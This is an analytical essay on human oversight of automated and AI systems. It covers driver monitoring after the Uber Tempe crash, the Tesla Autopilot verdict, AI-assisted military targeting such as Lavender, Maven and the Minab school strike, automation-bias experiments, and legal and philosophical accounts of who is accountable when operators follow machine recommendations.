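Such systems film the driver's face and use the position of the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking. Some also detect eyes that stay closed, a sign of sleep. In Uber's cars, a chime sounded when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber said it used the system for coaching.

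The delay before the chime must be long enough for drivers to check a mirror without setting it off, or they may learn to ignore it. But with a longer delay, the system misses more brief distractions. With a three-second delay, it would have missed 16 of Vasquez's 23 downward glances in the final minutes.

The chime would also have sounded only about three seconds before impact, leaving her one to two seconds to look up, notice Herzberg and start braking. An alert during her 26.5-second look earlier in the trip might have helped more, especially if a supervisor had seen the report promptly and called her.

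A gaze camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about it. Some of Casner and Schooler's airline pilots were probably facing their instruments while they daydreamed, and a gaze camera could have rated them as attentive.

The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the new cameras began to address Uber's poor oversight, but it gave no figures on how often operators looked away before and after these changes. Uber introduced the cameras along with new training and a lower speed limit, so this case can't show how much the cameras alone helped.

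A better test would give the cameras to only some operators, then compare how quickly the two groups responded to simulated hazards. Measuring only where operators looked could overstate the benefit, because they might learn to look at the road while thinking about something else.

Before the Tempe crash, the NTSB had already asked six makers of partly automated cars to improve how they detected inattentive drivers, following a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. Most responded with plans. The federal road-safety regulator was less demanding, and in its guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate".

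### The case against Vasquez

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges.

Polk also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably didn't show the scene accurately. Vasquez had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the television station KTNV, and Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. In a police test there, an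 officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in late August 2020, as Posky (2020) reported in *Uber Safety Driver Charged With Negligent Homicide in Arizona Test Incident*. They described her as the vehicle's "eyes and ears", according to TechYes' *Uber self driving fatal crash safety driver plead guilty*, and alleged that she had been watching the talent show *The Voice*. Her lawyers replied that she was only listening to the show and was checking company messages on Slack, Gizmodo reports.

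The NTSB's evidence fits the prosecution's account better but doesn't quite prove it, because the phone was out of the camera's view. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she hadn't. She also said that her company phone was on the passenger seat, whereas the video shows her looking towards the console, where she had put her personal phone.

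On either account she wasn't watching the road, but if she was reading work messages, Uber may have contributed to the distraction. A gaze camera would have detected nothing wrong if she had listened to the show with her eyes on the road.

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Negligent homicide would have carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

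Because of Vasquez's plea, no jury considered how far Uber's decisions should reduce her blame. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Vasquez's case only partly fits this description, because she could have put the phone away and braked. But she had no control over the disabled automatic braking, the software or the decision to make her work alone.

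### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case in Florida divided responsibility more explicitly. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

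In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla objected that the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the start, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*.

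The contrast with Tempe is partly legal. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, but a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. The decision not to prosecute Uber therefore doesn't mean the company bore no responsibility. Uber also had much more control over Vasquez's work than Tesla had over McGee's driving, since it chose her route and hours, trained her and could watch her on video. If a carmaker can share the blame for a customer's inattention, the argument that an employer can share the blame for an employee's seems at least as strong.

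The trial judge upheld the Tesla verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, also asked the court to reject any legal duty for carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. The appeal was still pending in early August 2026. If the court overturns only the punitive damages, Tesla will still owe about $43 million.

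## Human approval of AI-generated targets

Several militaries now use AI to suggest what or whom to attack, usually with a person approving each strike. Unlike Uber's operator, this person can't just look away, because no strike goes ahead until they respond. The danger is closer to the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents.

### From data to a strike

Software combines data such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications to identify a possible target, which may be a vehicle, a building or a named person. An analyst reviews the recommendation, a commander decides whether to strike, and a crew carries out any attack.

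Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the US military reviews fixed targets selected in advance. US Central Command keeps a list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, another step, called target vetting, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence but is optional.

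"Human review" can mean glancing at the software's summary, studying the image it used, or looking for new evidence. If the data are wrong or out of date, only looking for new evidence is likely to reveal the mistake.

### What +972 reported about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into the Israeli military's use of the Lavender system in Gaza. Abraham reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the part of the article that Progressive Hub reprinted, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

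The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reached 37,000 names at one point. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune (2024) summarised these claims but noted that the sources were anonymous and that it couldn't verify them.

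Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Longreads (2024) quotes him as saying he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Another source, identified as B., said verification took "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

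The Conversation describes two related systems that +972 also reported on. Habsora, or the Gospel, identifies buildings to bomb. The other system, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when people marked by Lavender return home, often to their families, so a mistake about one person could kill several others.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts", The Washington Times (2024) reported. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). A few days later, a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations, UPI reported.

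Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that it combines intelligence about suspected militants. The claims about the scores, the error rate, the length of the list and the 20-second reviews all rest on the officers' accounts. Testimony from six people with direct experience is substantial evidence, but they may not have known how other units worked.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests in a footnote that early reports that reviewers had only seconds to review a target were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both explanations could be true, since commanders could accept weak evidence and also allow hasty reviews.

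Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The finding supports the concern about errors but doesn't show how long reviewers spent looking for them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

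### Twenty seconds a name

If the officers' figures are right, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through 180 an hour. At an error rate of 10%, about 18 of those people are not militants. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, and the list would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

This assumes that "90% accurate" means nine out of ten people on the list were militants. It could instead mean that the system wrongly marked 10% of civilians, but in a territory of about two million people, that would have produced a list of about 200,000.

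Checking only that a target is a man removes only the women selected by mistake. If the software wrongly selects 18 people and two of them are women, the check misses the other 16. To find those errors, the reviewer would need evidence beyond the data the software used, because the men looked like militants in that data.

A more careful review would have taken far more work, though perhaps not an impossible amount. The Lieber Institute, citing +972, says that Lavender generated the 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war. To review them all in that time, working eight hours a day, the army would have needed:

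| Time per name | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 18 |
| 2 hours | 220 |

Analysts who can assess raw intelligence are scarce in wartime, and two hours may not be enough for a difficult case. Still, the table suggests that the 20-second review resulted partly from decisions about staffing and priorities. According to Fortune, the officers said they spent so little time because the list was long and most of the people on it were unimportant.

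Commanders could also have shortened the list by requiring a higher score. The cut-off score works much like a response criterion, so lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them. Reviewers then have less time for each name, and a larger share of the names are wrong.

### Maven and faster targeting

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven takes an observed threat, compares the available weapons and gives a commander options.

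Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven also uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for striking them. A reviewer may therefore receive a finished argument for an attack along with the recommendation, which could make it harder to notice what the argument leaves out.

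Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that relied on more than 2,000 support staff.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview quoted by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war, whereas one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning rather than final approval, so other people may have checked the targets afterwards.

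The United States used Maven extensively in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target, because many people could work at once and some sites had been on target lists for years. But an air force that can strike faster has to complete more checking beforehand.

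### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters of a series of preventable failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They blamed outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI.

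The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. By around 2017, walls separated the two, and satellite images from the next year showed brightly painted buildings and a football field, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but used a tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database.

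Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said identifying such problems was not its responsibility and there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

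If this account is right, the staff relied on Maven much as Wickens and colleagues' pilots relied on a silent alarm, although nobody seems to have built such an alarm into Maven. This resembles complacency more than automation bias, because the staff apparently left a check to Maven without finding out whether it performed it.

Targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school, so more time to review them might not have revealed the mistake. A current image or an internet search might have revealed it in minutes, since the school had its own website. According to the officials, no civilian-protection specialist reviewed the target before the strike.

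The role of AI is still uncertain. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame for compiling the faulty target list, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true if people supplied the wrong information and Maven turned it into a recommendation.

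David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings. In March, more than 120 members of Congress had asked whether a human had verified the target. That was a more useful question, because a commander can approve a strike without anybody having checked that the building is correctly identified in the database.

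### Better targeting and more targets

Targeting without AI also goes badly wrong. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's computer correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

Software could compare every target with recent satellite images and public maps, which tired people with a long list are unlikely to do. Zee News cites a person familiar with Palantir's new feature who says it has already found some anomalies. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school if someone had used it to check. These are good reasons to use AI to challenge targets as well as to propose them.

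A system can make fewer mistakes per target and still cause more mistakes overall. If a staff prepares 100 targets unaided and 15% are wrong, there are 15 mistakes. If software helps the same staff prepare 1,000 targets and only 5% are wrong, there are 50 mistakes.

Data from Somalia illustrate the problem of volume, although they can't isolate the effect of AI. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

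President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, which changed the rules for strikes there. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems fair, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

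Shabibi also describes a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had apparently detected a real vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it. People have to judge that, and they have more such judgements to make when software finds more objects.

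### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to unreliable advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

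The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed with them half the time. They completed 12 trials and never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

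The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second, people deferred 67.9% of the time to a humanoid robot that talked to them and 65.1% of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

Participants were wrong to assume that the robot was competent, but given that assumption, deferring to it was not necessarily poor reasoning. If a participant is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is equally accurate, the participant should consider each equally likely to be right when they disagree. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, which made deferring to it even more reasonable.

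Participants also had little chance to discover that the robot was unreliable. With a robot that was right 90% of the time, a participant with 72% accuracy would expect about four disagreements in 12 trials, and few people would notice the difference between that and the six that occurred.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military targeting, and participants did not need to be experts. A real reviewer can often look at the evidence again, whereas these participants had to rely on memory. But a reviewer with 20 seconds and no access to the raw intelligence may not be much better off, and may seldom learn which approvals were mistakes.

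### Spotting enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and time was limited to 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

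People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more understand its limits.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer does not necessarily show automation bias, because the AI's advice was sometimes right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

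In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The model adjusted for differences in practice scores, which mattered because the cadets started out much better at the task.

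Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the comparison group made little distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the experiment didn't vary their training, and the two surveys were three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest widespread distrust of AI, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce 519 trials with advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count cadets as having rejected the AI's advice even when they were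 right from the start and the AI agreed with them.

### Testing reviewers with wrong targets

The West Point experiment comes close to being a published military test with deliberately wrong recommendations, but its participants were students identifying pictures of aircraft for a small amount of course credit, not working analysts reviewing targets on the systems they use in war. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which suggests that published tests of this kind are rare at best.

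A military could test its reviewers by giving them old cases with known answers, some altered so that the target is wrong. For example, a supposed military site might now be a school, or a name might belong to the wrong man. The test should also include valid targets, to measure how often reviewers reject them by mistake. If 50 of 500 cases were wrong, a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each case would finish in under three hours. At ten minutes each, the test would take about 83 hours, but comparing the two results would show how many more errors reviewers catch with the extra time.

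Airports test screeners by inserting fictional bombs into X-ray images, and nobody gets hurt when a screener misses one. Inserting false targets into live operations would be much riskier, because somebody would have to stop the strike whenever a reviewer approved one. Exercises would avoid that danger, although reviewers might be more careful when they know they are being tested.

Militaries may not want to reveal their reviewers' weaknesses to an enemy, but they could still publish overall results, such as the share of wrong targets that reviewers caught and how long they had to review each target. Without such figures, a statement that a human approved every target gives little idea of how many mistakes the reviews prevented.

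## Who is accountable when an operator follows a recommendation

Human approval also gives investigators somebody to blame. Suppose an analyst has to review 180 recommendations an hour, which leaves 20 seconds for each, the time reportedly spent on Lavender's targets. She approves one that names the wrong man. A file she could have opened would have cleared him, but it takes ten minutes to read. Depending on her job, the police arrest him or an aircraft bombs his house. Should the analyst be held accountable, or the people who set her quota, or the company that developed the software?

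In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) treats responsibility as an obligation to do something and accountability as being prepared to explain what one did. Liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment. The analyst may owe an explanation without being guilty of anything.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, policing and border control. It gives some duties to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it.

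Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may be prone to automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

The duty is to make awareness possible, so a provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch a certain share of errors. But its broader requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" gives regulators a stronger argument against a system that nobody could realistically check.

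Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. A regulator could argue that an analyst with 20 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

Regulators can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. The two articles put no comparable duty on the individual reviewer, but her conduct could still matter. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, investigators will ask how closely people followed the instructions.

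The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory note) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

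A second check helps less if both people find the same cases difficult. Suppose 80% of false matches are easy to spot, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them. The other 20% are lookalikes, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 90% of those. One reviewer would confirm 26% of all false matches. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm the same false match only about 7% of the time, but because both tend to mistake the lookalikes, the figure is 17%.

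The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of its worst damage. The rule does not apply in these areas if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to the analyst's work if she selects targets for a European army.

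They don't yet apply to the police version either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them just before then. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as policing and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

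### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Under the January 2023 version, the military must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

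The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States has defended this flexibility in UN talks, arguing that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that such judgement doesn't require manual control of every shot. This is reasonable for missile defence, where a crew may have seconds to respond. But the same flexibility would let a commander argue that 20 seconds of review is appropriate for a target that has been on a list for weeks.

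An operator's approval also affects how closely officials examine a weapon before the military fields it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. New autonomous weapons generally need a review by senior officials, but semi-autonomous ones do not. Even a hurried approval might therefore be enough for a weapon to avoid that review. The directive covers weapon systems, so separate software that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

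International talks have not settled the question. A UN group of government experts has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and is due to report to a conference in November 2026. Its drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more precise than the American wording. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not agreed on one by early October.

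### Mistakes under the laws of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept some duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Ten minutes of reading might not have been feasible if the man in the analyst's case was about to launch a rocket, but it probably was if he was asleep at home and would be there the next night. The quota doesn't make the check infeasible as an incoming rocket would, because the commander chose the quota and could have changed it. This duty therefore falls heavily on the commander, and it may fall on the analyst too,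 depending on how much she helped plan the attack.

Failing to take precautions breaches the law, and the state may owe compensation for it, but it is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An analyst who honestly believed the man was a militant did not intend to attack a civilian, even if she was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases, so she would be at greater risk of conviction if she knew many of the names were wrong and didn't care.

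Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for his forces' crimes if he knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit those crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But if the analyst made an honest mistake, she committed no crime for which her commander could be responsible. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was guilty through his own conduct, for example by ordering strikes on people he knew were probably civilians.

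An operator's trust in the machine can protect both her and her commander from a war-crimes conviction. But the army can still discipline her for neglecting a duty, without proving that she meant any harm. The most junior person may therefore be the most likely to be punished, as with the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

### The case for holding the operator responsible

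An operator who approves a recommendation has the last chance to prevent a mistake. If she doesn't have to answer for that mistake, her approval is a formality, and everybody involved can blame the machine. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that software could weaken its users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. On this view, operators need to know that the decision is theirs, particularly when somebody could die.

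How much blame an operator deserves for following a recommendation depends partly on whether she knew about the evidence against it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which they think is plausibly negligence on the operator's part, people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong kind, people know about that evidence and follow the system anyway.

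Accountability then depends largely on what counts as "readily accessible". Vasquez, Uber's test driver in Tempe, only had to look up from her phone. The analyst had access to the file, but reading it would have used up the time she had for 30 cases. It would be fairer to call the analyst negligent if the contrary evidence had been on her screen.

### Blame and control

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains why the analyst may get more blame than she deserves. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Control of these systems was shared by many people and machines, but the public still looked for an individual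 who had made the mistake.

If people should be blamed according to how much control they had, an overseer with little control should get little blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An overseer needs to understand when something is wrong and have the power to change the outcome. The analyst could reject any recommendation, but 20 seconds was too little time for her to understand whether it was wrong.

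One objection is that the operator still had some control, since she could have complained about the quota or refused to approve people whose files she hadn't read. This objection has some force, especially when lives are at stake, but less if her supervisor would have replaced her with somebody quicker. Elish's idea also doesn't tell a court how to divide the blame. It is more useful as a warning against ending an investigation at the operator.

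### Can it be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers think that a machine can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could foresee. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to blame either of them.

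Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon chooses to attack soldiers who have surrendered. Neither its programmers nor the commander chose this attack, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon could behave unpredictably. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

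One reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine can be held accountable for taking that risk, much as an officer is accountable for firing artillery that may go astray. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that holding the officer responsible would become less fair as weapons made more of their own decisions.

The reply seems stronger for the analyst's software. If the developer has measured the error rate, people can predict roughly how many recommendations will be wrong, even if they can't predict which ones. A commander who knows this and still sets a 20-second quota has made a choice with foreseeable consequences.

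A court can also order compensation without finding anybody morally at fault. This would help the victim's family, but it wouldn't fully answer Sparrow, who asked who deserves blame for the death. Others accept that some deaths are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. That is harder to accept when an organisation saved time by skipping the check that would have prevented the death.

### Making developers and employers pay

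Developers and employers are usually better able than an operator to prevent mistakes. Developers can measure the error rate and make contrary evidence easier to see, and employers can hire more reviewers or lower the quota. Both benefit from the system and can insure against its failures. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation, which supports looking beyond the operator when assigning accountability.

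Employers in many countries already have to compensate people whom their employees negligently injure at work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. Injured people will be able to claim compensation from a developer without proving that it was careless, but they will still have to prove that the software was defective. A Florida jury also held a developer, Tesla, partly responsible for a crash that a distracted driver had caused.

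Making a developer pay would also do little to change the employer's behaviour if the developer had recommended ten minutes per case and had no say in the quota. High damages might discourage companies from selling systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. Military suppliers in the United States have additional protection, because courts often shield them from claims about designs that the government approved.

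### When oversight rules protect the system

Ben Green makes a different objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by letting officials describe a system as safe because a person checks it. When the system fails, officials can blame that person. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgement.

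Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under this approach, the analyst's employer would have had to test whether people can spot wrong names in 20 seconds, and would probably have found that they can't.

Green's proposal would delay deployment, which matters if the existing process is worse than the algorithm. Weak oversight may also be better than none, since a reviewer catches a few errors and gives an injured person someone to complain to. But neither point justifies claiming that untested oversight works. The EU AI Act goes part of the way towards Green's proposal by requiring that people can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require an experiment to prove that they can.

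### Does accountability make people check?

The case for holding operators accountable would be stronger if accountability made them more attentive. The best-known evidence on this comes from Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who studied students in a simulated flight. The students kept a moving target centred, tracked their position on a map and watched several gauges, while an automated aid signalled when to respond.

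In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students who were under no special accountability. Half of them had an aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right. Psychologists call the missed events errors of omission and the wrong instructions that students followed errors of commission.

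The students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid. An operator who relies on a good aid may therefore make fewer mistakes in total but more of the kind that get people punished.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors of both omission and commission. This finding does not support quotas, which hold reviewers accountable for their speed.

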